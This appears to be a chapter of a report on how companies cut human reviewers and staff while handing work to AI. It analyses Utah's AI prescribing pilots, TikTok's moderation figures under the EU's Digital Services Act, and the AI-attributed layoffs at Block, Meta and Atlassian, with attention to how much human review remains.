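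Nolla's AI prescribing pilot in Utah reduces human review in three stages, according to the company's description in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors separately approve each prescription before the patient gets it. From then until the 500th patient, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a doctor reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI escalates. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95 percent agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. If the first began when Nolla announced the pilot on October 5, sampling can't start before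 December 28.

With only one ordinary case in ten reviewed, the final stage mainly measures the AI's error rate, so that the state can bring back fuller review if the rate rises. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to this kind of design. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), about the state's earlier pilots, warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The warning is accurate, but whether it matters depends on how much harm a wrong prescription can do before someone notices. Patients can usually stop using an unsuitable acne cream easily, but reviewing one case in ten would be hard to defend for a drug that can cause lasting damage within a week.

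The thresholds are weaker than they sound. If none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. The agreement target is also weak, because the doctors judge prescriptions the AI has already written, and automation bias could raise agreement without improving the prescriptions. The test would be stronger if some doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

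In Utah's older pilot, the agreement rate depended on whether a second doctor's review was counted. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that agreement rose to 97 percent after a second doctor's review. Doctronic would therefore have met a 95 percent threshold like Nolla's only after the second review.

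Those disagreements are also reassuring. The doctors initially rejected about one recommendation in eleven, so they were not approving everything automatically. The second review sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so the first doctors may have been wrong in more of those cases than the AI was.

Doctronic's pilot has also moved more slowly than its critics feared. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state objecting to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The pilot was still in that phase, its first, when its five-month results came out.

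#### What a layoff announcement leaves out

Neither example is perfect, but both give outsiders far more to judge than a company usually does when it dismisses reviewers.

| | Swedish trial | Utah acne pilot | Typical layoff announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company or researchers compare the AI with | Two radiologists, with women assigned at random | Doctors' views of the same cases | Nothing, or unpublished internal results |
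| What would count as failure | Too many cancers that screening missed | Too much disagreement, or any serious harm | Not stated |
| When human review falls | Within a trial, for one group | In stages, after each target is met | On the day the staff leave, or earlier |
| Review that remains | At least one radiologist for each woman | A 10 percent sample, side effects and escalated cases | Rarely stated |
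| Who approves the next step | Health services, using published results | The state, in writing | The company |

The published parts of Meta's memo about its risk reviewers included no error rates. TikTok is unusual in publishing accuracy figures for its moderation.

Companies can't always claim that such evidence is too expensive. For a few days, the refund shop could pay a random half of its refunds without the clerk's approval, and ask someone who doesn't know which ones the clerk reviewed to re-examine them all. With about 600 refunds in each group, the shop would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 2 percent error rate with the careful clerk and a 5 percent rate without a clerk. Detecting the inattentive clerk's effect would take about 28,000 refunds in each group. But the shop wouldn't need to go that far, because it would already have learned from the first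 600 refunds paid without approval that the agent gets about one in twenty wrong.

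## Content moderation: reviewer cuts with published figures

Few companies publish how many reviewers they have or how often their software is wrong. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires social media platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the European Union to publish both at least every six months. It has applied to the first of these platforms since August 2023, so outsiders can follow a cut in reviewers through several years of figures. TikTok is the most useful case, because its EU moderator count has fallen by about two-fifths since 2024 while its software has made a growing share of the decisions.

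### What the reports contain

Moderators are reviewers, but most of what they check comes from users rather than AI. According to TikTok's report for the last three months of 2023, software screens each upload before anyone but the uploader can see it. The software removes videos that clearly break the rules, and a moderator decides doubtful cases. Moderators also review appeals, videos that users report, and videos that become popular.

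When the software removes a video by itself, no person sees the decision before it takes effect, and a person may never see it unless the uploader appeals. Those removals are unsupervised unless staff also regularly check a sample of them.

Platforms originally chose how to present their figures, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template for figures from July 2025 onwards. The following parts of the template matter most for judging human review.

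| Figure in the report | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators, with employees and contractors listed separately | Whether checking has moved to outside firms | It counts full-time equivalents, not people |
| Moderators by language | Where review is thin | Someone who knows three languages appears three times |
| Decisions made only by automated means | How much takes effect without a person | It depends on which kinds of content the platform counts |
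| Precision of the software | How many of its removals were right | It ignores harmful posts that stayed up |
| Recall of the software | How much rule-breaking content it caught | The platform has to estimate what it missed |
| Complaints, and how many decisions the platform reversed | Mistakes that users noticed | Most people never complain |

The DSA does not set a minimum number of moderators. When asked about changes at TikTok, the Commission's Executive Vice-President Virkkunen replied that the law allows automated moderation if platforms are open about its use and accuracy (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025). Platforms must still enforce their rules diligently, and qualified staff must oversee complaints. So the people who handle appeals have some legal protection, as the German radiologists do, but those who screen posts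 do not.

### TikTok's moderator count

TikTok had 6,125 EU moderators in September 2023, according to Agence France-Presse's *TikTok removed 4mn ‘violative’ videos in EU last month*. The number peaked at 6,354 in the October 2024 report. Social Media Today reports 3,738 moderators for the first half of 2026, 41 percent below the peak but 64 more than in the previous half-year.

| Period | EU moderators | Items removed | Change in what TikTok counts |
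|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 | 13.0 million in three months | |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 | Over 22 million | |
| July–December 2024 | 5,807 | 22.7 million | Adds TikTok Shop |
| January–June 2025 | About 4,500 | 27.8 million | |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 | 112 million | Adds comments; standard template begins |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 | 104 million | |

TikTok's total number of moderators rose by 67 between the first two rows. But Kroet reports in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* that the number with no assigned language, who review profiles and photos, went from 413 to 1,508. The number assigned to a language therefore fell by about 1,000, or 17 percent, including drops of 836 for English and 240 for German. Moderators who check profile pictures can't replace those who judge whether a German joke is a threat, so TikTok's capacity to review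 speech was already shrinking while its total rose.

Part of the fall in the second half of 2025 may come from a change in how moderators are counted. TikTok's earlier reports gave the number of people, whereas the template asks for full-time equivalents, so two moderators who each work half the week now count as one. But most of the decline came earlier: by mid-2025 the count was already 26 percent lower than in September 2023, according to Social Media Today, the source of the table's figure of about 4,500.

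#### How much people still decide

Software's share of removals has risen even more sharply than the number of moderators has fallen. In the last three months of 2023, software made 49 percent of removals under TikTok's Community Guidelines. In the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of about 104 million removals happened without human review.

Comments account for some of that rise. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that TikTok included them for the first time in the second half of 2025, when total removals quadrupled. Suppose TikTok went on removing 28 million videos, livestreams and adverts, 80 percent of them automatically, and added 84 million comments, 98 percent of them automatically. The overall share would jump to about 94 percent even though nothing had changed in how TikTok reviewed videos. (The 80 percent is realistic. TikTok's *Digital Services Act*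 (2024) gives that figure for videos in the first half of 2024, up from 62 percent the year before.)

The number of removals that still involve a person is more informative. It was about 6.5 million over three months at the end of 2023, or 2.2 million a month. In the first half of 2026 it was about 6.1 million, or 1 million a month, including any comments that people removed. Human removals therefore fell by more than half while the number of moderators fell by about 40 percent, so monthly removals per moderator fell from roughly 345 to 275.

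That is what one would expect if software had taken over work that moderators used to do. If TikTok had dismissed moderators and left their work to the rest, removals per moderator would probably have risen. This isn't proof, because moderators also spend time on posts they leave up, and the cases that still reach them may be harder. They may also be finding less because they have less time to look.

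### About 2.5 million wrong removals

For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million items, that automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, and that TikTok found 97.6 percent of automated decisions to be correct. The other 2.4 percent were presumably wrong:

**112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million wrong removals**

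That is nearly 14,000 a day. The estimate is rough, mainly because it is unclear how TikTok decides whether a removal was correct. In its first DSA report, TikTok judged automated removals by the outcomes of users' appeals. If it still does, a wrong removal counts as correct whenever the user doesn't appeal, and the true number of wrong removals is higher than 2.5 million. If TikTok instead has people re-examine a random sample, 2.5 million is a fair estimate.

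The accuracy rate may also cover more than removals. From its second report, TikTok's rate included restrictions, which leave a post online but limit who sees it, for example by hiding it from under-18s. This probably explains a mismatch in the figures for late 2024. TikTok reported 99.1 percent accuracy, which would mean about 200,000 mistakes among its 22.7 million removals, but it reinstated almost 1.5 million items after users objected, according to The Star's *TikTok reaches 159 million monthly active users in Europe* (2025).

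TikTok restricted 60.7 million items in the last three months of 2023, nearly five times as many as it removed. At that pace, removals and restrictions together would total about 147 million in half a year, and 0.9 percent of that is 1.3 million, close to the number reinstated. If removals are wrong more often than restrictions, applying the combined rate to removals alone underestimates the number of wrong removals. The estimate of 2.5 million could be too low for the same reason.

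#### Did the error rate triple?

In August 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) put the accuracy of its moderation systems at 99.2 percent for the first half of the year. Accuracy for the second half was 97.6 percent, so the apparent error rate rose from 0.8 to 2.4 percent just after TikTok had cut more than a quarter of its moderators. The timing alone doesn't show that the cuts caused the increase.

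But TikTok started counting comments and using the new template in the same half-year. A comment is often a few words that make sense only alongside the video and the other replies, so software may well misjudge comments more often than videos. Under the template, platforms also report precision separately from overall accuracy, and TikTok may have calculated the two numbers differently. The cuts could still have contributed, since moderators' decisions help to train the software. Testing this would require the precision for videos alone before and after July 2025. Platforms can report text and video separately under the template, but they don't have to.

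Comparing countries doesn't show a simple link between the number of moderators and the error rate. At the end of 2023 TikTok had 837 German-language moderators and 38 for Slovak, yet its automated decisions were wrong 2.4 percent of the time in Germany and 0.4 percent in Slovakia. The two countries differ in too many ways for these figures to show that moderators make no difference. Following one country over time would be a better test, and Germany is a good candidate because it lost so many moderators early.

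### Harmful posts that stay up

All of these error rates measure wrongful removal. A system with high precision can still miss many harmful videos, which is the mistake that worries a parent whose child sees one encouraging self-harm.

Suppose users post 1,000 videos that break the rules. The software removes 500 videos, of which 488 broke the rules. Its precision is 97.6 percent, the same as TikTok's, but its recall is only 48.8 percent, because 512 rule-breaking videos are still online. The platform could raise precision further by setting the software to remove only the most obvious cases, but that would leave more rule-breaking videos online.

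The missed videos are the equivalent of the refund shop's escaped errors, and losing moderators would do the most damage by adding to them. TikTok says its software removes the clearest violations and its moderators handle misinformation, hate speech and harassment, where context matters. If moderators leave and nothing replaces them, more of this material can get through even if the software's precision stays the same.

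Social Media Today's account of the report for early 2025 is more optimistic. It notes that "automated detection" rose from 49 percent in 2023 to 90 percent for mental and behavioural health, and from 38 to 77 percent for youth safety. These look like shares of the posts TikTok removed, though, and such a share can rise because moderators are finding fewer posts. If software finds 40 harmful posts and moderators find 60, the automated share is 40 percent. If TikTok then cuts its moderators and they find only ten, the share rises to 80 percent, but TikTok removes 50 fewer harmful posts.

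TikTok was removing more posts overall for youth safety violations, which makes that explanation less likely. But the starting figure is unreliable. For the last three months of 2023, TikTok's report lists only 12,001 of the 1.9 million removals in that category as automatic, or 0.6 percent.

The template also requires two figures that would help more, the software's recall and a measure of how much users are exposed to rule-breaking content, such as its share of all views. Exposure is the better measure of the whole system because it also reflects what moderators catch and how quickly. If a platform cut its moderators and exposure stayed flat for a year or two, measured the same way throughout, that would be good evidence that it didn't need them. Even then, someone has to decide which of the viewed posts broke the rules, and if the same software does that, the exposure figure will leave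 out the posts the software missed the first time.

### Where the moderators' work went

TikTok's best-known cuts were at particular offices. In 2024 it closed a moderation team of about 300 people in the Netherlands and cut fewer than 500 jobs in Malaysia. In Berlin it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150, whose members went on strike in July 2025. Their union, ver.di, said AI and outside contractors would take over the work. The following month TikTok put several hundred British jobs at risk and said the work would move to other European offices and outside providers.

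So at least some of this work went to other people, not to AI. The British cut also came shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. The Communication Workers Union accused TikTok of trying to break the union, which the company denied. A wish to avoid a union would explain why TikTok chose London, but not why its software was making more decisions everywhere.

The DSA count is better evidence than these announcements because it covers the people who moderate TikTok's EU service, wherever they work. If TikTok moves a German-language job from Berlin to Lisbon, the count stays the same. Under the new template, it also stays the same if a contractor takes over the job, although the job moves from the employee line to the contractor line. The count probably never included most of the Malaysian jobs.

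The Dutch and Berlin cuts total about 450 jobs, but the EU count fell by about 2,600 from its peak. Even if 400 of the British staff moderated EU posts, the three cuts would account for only a third of the fall. The rest must have come from other dismissals, people who left without being replaced, smaller contracts with outside firms or the new way of counting.

The real decline may also be larger than 41 percent. TikTok's early reports count "people dedicated to the moderation of content" without separating employees from contractors, and they may have left out some contractors whom the template now includes.

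### What outsiders find when they check

Platforms measure their own accuracy, so an independent check is valuable. The DSA lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the centre has judged platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases and complains of striking, recurring problems. In some cases platforms wrongly left posts up, and in others they wrongly removed posts or accounts.

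In February 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported that users had brought 173 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2024. The bodies closed 59, disagreeing with TikTok in 17, agreeing in 13 and ending the other 29 without a formal decision. TikTok therefore lost 57 percent of the decided cases. It claimed an accuracy of 99.1 percent for the same half-year.

Both figures can be right. People rarely dispute a removal unless they think they will win, so the disputed cases are mostly wrong removals. Suppose 2.4 percent of removals are wrong, and a user whose post was wrongly removed is 100 times as likely to dispute it as a user whose post broke the rules. About 71 percent of disputes would then concern wrong removals, even though the software was right 97.6 percent of the time.

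An overturn rate is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a platform errs, and 30 decisions would be too few in any case. A change in the rate can be more informative if the same kinds of users keep bringing the same kinds of cases. Individual rulings can also reveal specific weaknesses that an average accuracy figure would not show, for example if an outside body keeps finding that a platform misreads satire in Polish.

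Regulators are another outside check, but opening an investigation doesn't show that job cuts weakened moderation. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened one into TikTok in July 2026, less than a year after the company announced its British cuts. An investigation begins with a suspicion and may concern the design of a service, which moderators don't control. When the European Commission opened its own investigation in February 2024, covering the protection of minors and addictive design among other things, TikTok's moderator count was close to its highest. To link the cuts to a failure, Ofcom would have to find something like slower responses to user reports, or more harmful posts wrongly left up, after the British work moved.

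### Meta's condition for replacing moderators

In March 2026, Meta said it would replace outside moderators with AI once the AI consistently outperformed its existing methods. It reportedly intends to increase the share of this work it automates from about 50 percent to more than 90 percent.

A cut in contract reviewers wouldn't show in Meta's headcount, but for Europe it should show as a lower contractor figure in the DSA template. If the employee figure rose at the same time, Meta would be bringing some of the checking in-house.

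Making the cut depend on the AI's performance is better than dismissing people and hoping the AI does well. It also resembles the Utah acne pilot, where the AI gets more freedom as it meets targets. But in Utah the state has to approve each step, whereas Meta decides what "better" means, runs the tests and judges the results. Meta had similar control when it automated the work of its product-risk reviewers.

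A convincing test would be randomised and blind, like the one the refund shop could run. It would report both missed violations and wrongful removals, since an AI can easily reduce one by increasing the other. It would also give separate results for small languages, because an average across all of Meta's users could hide a serious decline in them.

The 50 and 90 percent figures need to be read as carefully as TikTok's, because they could be shares of removals, of all decisions or of hours worked. Easy cases inflate the first two, as they do in customer support.

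### Why filters are an imperfect guide to agents

Automated moderation is much older than AI agents. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms and found that the vast majority were automated. TikTok's tools in 2023 were lists of forbidden words, models that recognise objects in images, and digital fingerprints that match new uploads to videos it had already removed. Each of these tools makes one judgement about one post and is not an agent, so we can learn little from TikTok's record up to then about how an agent behaves when nobody is checking it.

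Filters are also easier to leave unchecked than agents. A platform can restore a video it removed by mistake, as TikTok did almost 1.5 million times in half a year, but a payment or database deletion made by an agent may be irreversible. Users also notice when their posts disappear, and the DSA gives them a right to complain. If an agent makes a mistake in a company's accounts, people outside the company may not know enough to object.

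The lessons about how to read the evidence do carry over. TikTok's automated share measures usage, and the addition of comments inflated it. The moderator count was a useful check on that share, and together they support the conclusion that people now make far fewer of these decisions than in 2023. Even though a law requires TikTok to publish its figures for staffing, automation and wrongful removal, they don't show whether more harmful posts get through.

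The comparison with agents may become closer, because TikTok said in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* that it was piloting large language models, the technology behind today's agents, to make moderation faster and more accurate. If these models start to take the ambiguous cases that TikTok has left to people, the number of removals made by people should fall well below 1 million a month. The next chance to check will be the report for the second half of 2026, due by the end of February 2027.

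## Testing the cost-cutting explanation: engineering and corporate layoffs

European law requires TikTok to publish its moderator numbers and error rates. Companies rarely publish comparable data on their engineers, managers or finance staff, so when a company attributes job cuts among these staff to AI, outsiders have to rely on its accounts, job adverts and public remarks. These records are still useful because each possible reason for a cut should produce different evidence in them.

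| Reason for the cut | What public records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-hiring | Staff numbers have grown faster than the business since 2019 | The business has grown faster than staff numbers |
| Paying for AI | Spending on data centres and computing rises as jobs go | Technology spending is flat or falling |
| Relocation | Adverts for the same jobs in cheaper countries or at contractors | No such adverts within a year |
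| Anticipation | Reasons in the future tense, and no working system on the day of the cut | A system that already did the work |
| Substitution | A named system does named tasks, output and quality hold up, and the firm doesn't rehire | More errors, slower work or a return to hiring |

A cut can match several rows at once. The table leaves out profit because cutting jobs for almost any of these reasons should raise profit for a while, since the firm is paying fewer people.

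Healthy results before a cut don't point to AI either. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, announced 1,700 job cuts in January 2026 after its annual sales had risen 16 percent. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief blamed bloat and inefficient layers, and that the company said it was acting "at a moment of strength". A few weeks later, the finance chief of Block, a payments company, used nearly the same phrase about a cut that Block attributed to AI.

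### Block

Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On February 26, 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus staff. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he told shareholders, according to Kurtenbach (2026).

#### Did it have too many people?

Dorsey accepts that Block over-hired during the pandemic, partly because it built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. He says the company corrected this in 2024 and that over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity" (Estrada, 2026, *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). Block had already made cuts of 8 percent in 2023 and another 8 percent in 2024, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Less than three weeks before the AI announcement, it was warning hundreds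 of employees that they might lose their jobs in an efficiency drive affecting up to 10 percent of staff (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*).

The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, answers the over-hiring charge with gross profit per employee. The headcounts for 2019 and 2023 below come from Parameter.

| | Employees | Gross profit per employee |
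|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | About $500,000 |
| 2023 peak | About 13,000 | About $500,000 |
| 2025 | Just over 10,000 | About $1 million |
| 2026, after the cut | Under 6,000 | About $2 million, if Block meets its targets |

By 2025, each employee brought in about twice as much as in 2019, so Block does not meet the simple test for over-hiring. But the last row does not strengthen Ahuja's case, because removing 40 percent of the staff raises the amount per employee by two-thirds even if nobody works any better, and the 18 percent growth Block was forecasting would account for the rest of the increase.

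Gross profit also overstates the gains from lending more, because Block records bad loans as a separate expense. Its losses on loans and transactions rose 65.6 percent to $601.7 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*. Subtracting those losses in both years lowers gross profit growth from 22 percent to about 15 percent. A lender can double its loans without doubling its staff, so part of the rise in gross profit per employee probably reflects a change in what Block sells. A company that matches its 2019 ratio may also still employ more people than it needs. Over-hiring therefore remains a plausible reason for some of the 4,000 cuts, but Block's accounts don't show how many.

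There is less evidence that Block cut jobs to pay for AI. Its product development spending fell 11 percent in the third quarter, to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report on its results. Ahuja expected Block to keep hiring in sales and AI engineering. Adverts abroad for the jobs it cut would be evidence that it had relocated them.

#### What the AI could do in February

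Block could name a working system, its agent goose, which it had used internally for about 18 months. Ahuja said output per engineer had risen 40 percent since September. She gave the example of a model for judging lending risk, which used to take a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time.

But if engineers produce 40 percent more, a company needs about 29 percent fewer of them to produce the same output. Block cut more than 40 percent of its whole workforce while promising to grow, and Ahuja's figure doesn't cover lawyers, recruiters or support staff.

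Dorsey's account of how Block chose the number also sounds partly anticipatory. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which he said that Block's leaders had tried the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI around the turn of the year. They asked how few people they would need to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and deliver the growth they had promised investors while rebuilding the company around AI. The decision took about three weeks. They kept some extra staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did", he said.

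Ahuja called the cut the result of a "two-year journey". Both accounts can be true, since Block spent two years building tools and then three weeks deciding what to do about them. Three weeks is too short to test whether 6,000 people can do the work of 10,000, however good the models are. Ahuja also acknowledged that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term, which wouldn't happen if agents had already taken over that work.

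The question about regulators matters most for human review. A company that keeps only as many people as its regulators require will keep the legally required checks but may drop its voluntary ones.

Former employees' accounts are too few to settle much. Briefly's *AI skills don't guarantee your job. Just ask these laid-off Block employees* quotes Ivan Ureña-Valdes, a data analyst who had expected AI to lead to job losses eventually but "just didn't think it would be right now". Fortune (2026) describes an employee who joined Block to build AI and lost her job weeks later.

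#### What has happened to the work

The best evidence for substitution is a May shareholder letter attached to Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). By mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January. The rate of incidents following a change was more than 40 percent lower in the first quarter than in the previous one, and Block said the rate had continued to fall after the layoffs.

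Suppose Block cut 40 percent of its engineers, the same share it cut across the whole company. Total changes would then have risen by about half, and with 40 percent fewer incidents per change, total incidents would have fallen by about a tenth. Substitution predicts this combination of more work and slightly fewer failures.

Those figures could have other causes. Block itself credited a broader reliability effort as well as AI. If Block dismissed the engineers who wrote the least code, the average code per engineer would rise even without AI. If agents split their work into many small changes, the incident rate per change would fall even if the software broke just as often. Hours of downtime each quarter would be a better measure, because neither of these two effects could distort it.

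Block's profits have risen sharply, but they don't show whether agents have replaced the staff it cut, because cutting a job saves the same amount whether an agent, a colleague or nobody takes over the work. Adjusted operating income, which leaves out restructuring and some other costs, rose from $480 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $923 million a year later. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to lending. That looks too strong, because Block expects the February cuts to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which is about half of the increase.

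Block has rehired very few of the 4,000 people it laid off in February. Drecksler (2026), in *Block rehires at least four employees after February layoffs*, reports that some returned after their managers argued for them, and that Block blamed at least one dismissal on a clerical error. The four known rehires are one in a thousand of those laid off, so they don't indicate that the cut failed.

Instead, Block told more employees on November 4 that it was cutting their jobs, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays a Business Insider report. The notice named customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. It mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI, and Block hasn't disclosed how many people were affected. In February, Dorsey had defended making a single large cut by arguing that repeated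 rounds destroy morale and trust.

The November cut may be more informative about human review than the February one, even if it is much smaller. At a payments company, risk operations staff often examine suspicious transactions and decide whether to block an account. Block has moved towards unsupervised operation if agents now make those decisions and nobody checks them, but not if software only sorts the cases before a person decides. The job titles and an account of what happens when a customer appeals would help establish which is true.

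Dorsey's explanation has also shifted. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he attributed the February layoffs to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information. His first message had already praised "smaller and flatter teams". A company can remove layers of management without AI.

Dorsey's claims about Block are also partly advertising, like Salesforce's claim about its support staff. Block has launched Builderlab, a platform that offers its internal AI tools to other businesses, and it expects its first direct revenue from AI tools in the fourth quarter. In August, Dorsey told investors that Block shipped products faster with nearly half its staff gone and that other companies could copy it, according to Adams (2026) in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*.

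#### Who approves the code

In the first two weeks of April, AI tools reviewed over 90 percent of proposed changes to Block's live software. One of them, Builderbot, was making 15 percent of all changes, with people only deciding whether to release them. By June, AI agents helped write and review nearly all changes, according to Pulse 2.0's *Block*.

Engineers therefore still supervise Builderbot's changes, but their approval may be a weak check. An engineer who handles 2.5 times as many changes in the same number of hours has 60 percent less time for each. Block hasn't said how often its engineers reject what Builderbot proposes, or whether a person also reads the changes that AI has reviewed. Planting known faults, as the refund shop could do with its clerks, would show whether engineers catch them before approving a change.

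### Meta and Atlassian: cutting jobs to pay for AI

On April 23, 2026, Meta told staff that it would lay off about 10 percent of them on May 20. China Daily's *Meta to cut 10% staff amid AI push* (2026) gives Meta's headcount at the end of 2025 as 78,865, so the cut was roughly 8,000 jobs. Meta also decided not to fill 6,000 vacancies, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Together these come to about 14,000 posts, but a count of layoffs would include only the 8,000.

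In a memo, Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, gave two reasons for the layoffs. One was efficiency, and the other was "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making" (The Next Web, 2026). Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025. The company first forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, then raised that to between $125 billion and $145 billion (Fortune, 2026). Layoffs alongside rising capital spending are what we would expect if Meta were cutting jobs to pay for AI, and the company's own explanation is consistent with that.

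Meta's capital spending is rising by at least $53 billion. If each of the 14,000 posts would have cost $400,000 a year, the cuts save $5.6 billion, or about a tenth of that increase at most. The cuts help reported profit more, because companies spread the cost of servers over several years but count salaries immediately.

In the quoted explanation, Gale doesn't claim that agents had taken over the work, so the announcement is weak evidence that agents replaced staff. Human review may still have shrunk, even though Meta never said it was replacing reviewers. Engineering and product teams were the most affected, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, and engineers commonly check each other's code. If those who remain use agents to write more code, fewer people will have more code to check.

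The software company Atlassian was more direct in March, when it said cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", according to The Irish Times. That is useful evidence about where the money went, but not about who does the work now.

### Do investors reward the AI explanation?

Many sceptics think executives credit AI for layoffs because shareholders like to hear it. Block is the obvious example. Its shares closed at $54.53 before the February layoff announcement and rose to nearly $69 in after-hours trading, though the gain had shrunk to 16 percent by the next day's close. On November 4, after strong quarterly results, they reached $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block* (2026), about 61 percent above their price before the announcement.

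Block was unusual. A Financial Times analysis, published in The Irish Times, found that fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced over the past year led to a higher share price the following day. Over the next 30 trading days, the companies did almost 10 percent worse than the Nasdaq index.

This weakens the claim that blaming AI for job cuts reliably raises a company's share price, but it doesn't rule out that executives do it for that reason. They may remember that Block's shares jumped and not know how the average company's shares did. Many of the companies making these cuts were software firms whose shares had already fallen because investors feared AI would hurt their business, so they might have trailed the index anyway. A fairer comparison would match each company with a similar one that cut jobs without mentioning AI.

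Even then, the result would reflect what investors believe. They gain from lower costs whether an agent replaced the staff or the company never needed them, so a rising share price is almost no evidence that AI is doing the work.

### The sceptics' case

Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. He thinks many of the announcements are meant to impress investors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that employed too many people. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sells the technology, said in February that some firms were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though he added that some of the displacement was real (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*). His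 admission is more credible because he has little reason to play down what AI can do.

*AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, published by the research company Forrester in January 2026, states that many companies announcing AI layoffs have no mature, tested system ready to fill the roles. Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder has been asking such companies whether they have one, and says the answer is no nine times out of ten, according to IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*. Forrester thinks a company with a genuine case should be able to show tools running in its main operations and not just in trials, measured gains in particular tasks, a timetable for expanding the tools, and a plan for the affected workers. Block could show at least the first two for engineering, but it has published much less about its other departments.

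Forrester is also the source of the widely repeated figure that 55 percent of employers regret laying people off because of AI. This survey result comes from a separate set of predictions for 2026, not the January forecast, according to Custers in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired*. Forrester also predicts that about half of these layoffs will be quietly reversed, often with workers abroad or on lower pay, as The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* notes. An employer might regret a cut because it damaged morale, even if the agent did the work well.

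In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, about 60 percent of executives reported anticipatory cuts. By Custers' account, only 2 percent had made large layoffs tied to AI they had actually put in place. Anticipatory cuts therefore seem far more common than substitution, but part of the gap comes from the wording, because the 60 percent includes reductions of any size and the 2 percent only large ones. A firm that replaced five people with a working agent would not be counted in the 2 percent.

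In a late 2025 Gartner survey of large enterprises, 80 percent had reduced staff after starting automation projects, according to CIO (2026). But companies that earned a high return on automation had cut jobs at about the same pace as those that earned little or lost money. If working systems were the main cause of the cuts, the companies with the best systems should have cut more.

Job cuts may even make AI less useful. Researchers writing in Fortune (August 2026) compared millions of employee reviews with companies' financial results, AI investments and layoffs. They found that layoffs made workers think worse of AI, and that workers' attitudes to AI were one of the strongest predictors of how productive a company became when using it. Employees who fear losing their jobs to an agent have little reason to report its mistakes carefully or teach it what they know.

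### Why an older finding may not fit a newer cut

These arguments are a reason to doubt an announcement that offers no details, but they don't show that any particular company still has people doing the work. Most of them show only that there was another cause. The refund shop, for example, laid off eight people, three of them because of its agent. Critics could have proved that the shop had over-hired and still been wrong to deny that the agent caused those three layoffs.

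What is true of most companies may also not be true of most lost jobs. Suppose nine companies without a working system cut 100 jobs each, and a tenth with a good one cuts 4,000. Gownder would be right about nine of the ten companies, but more than 80 percent of the lost jobs would be at the tenth.

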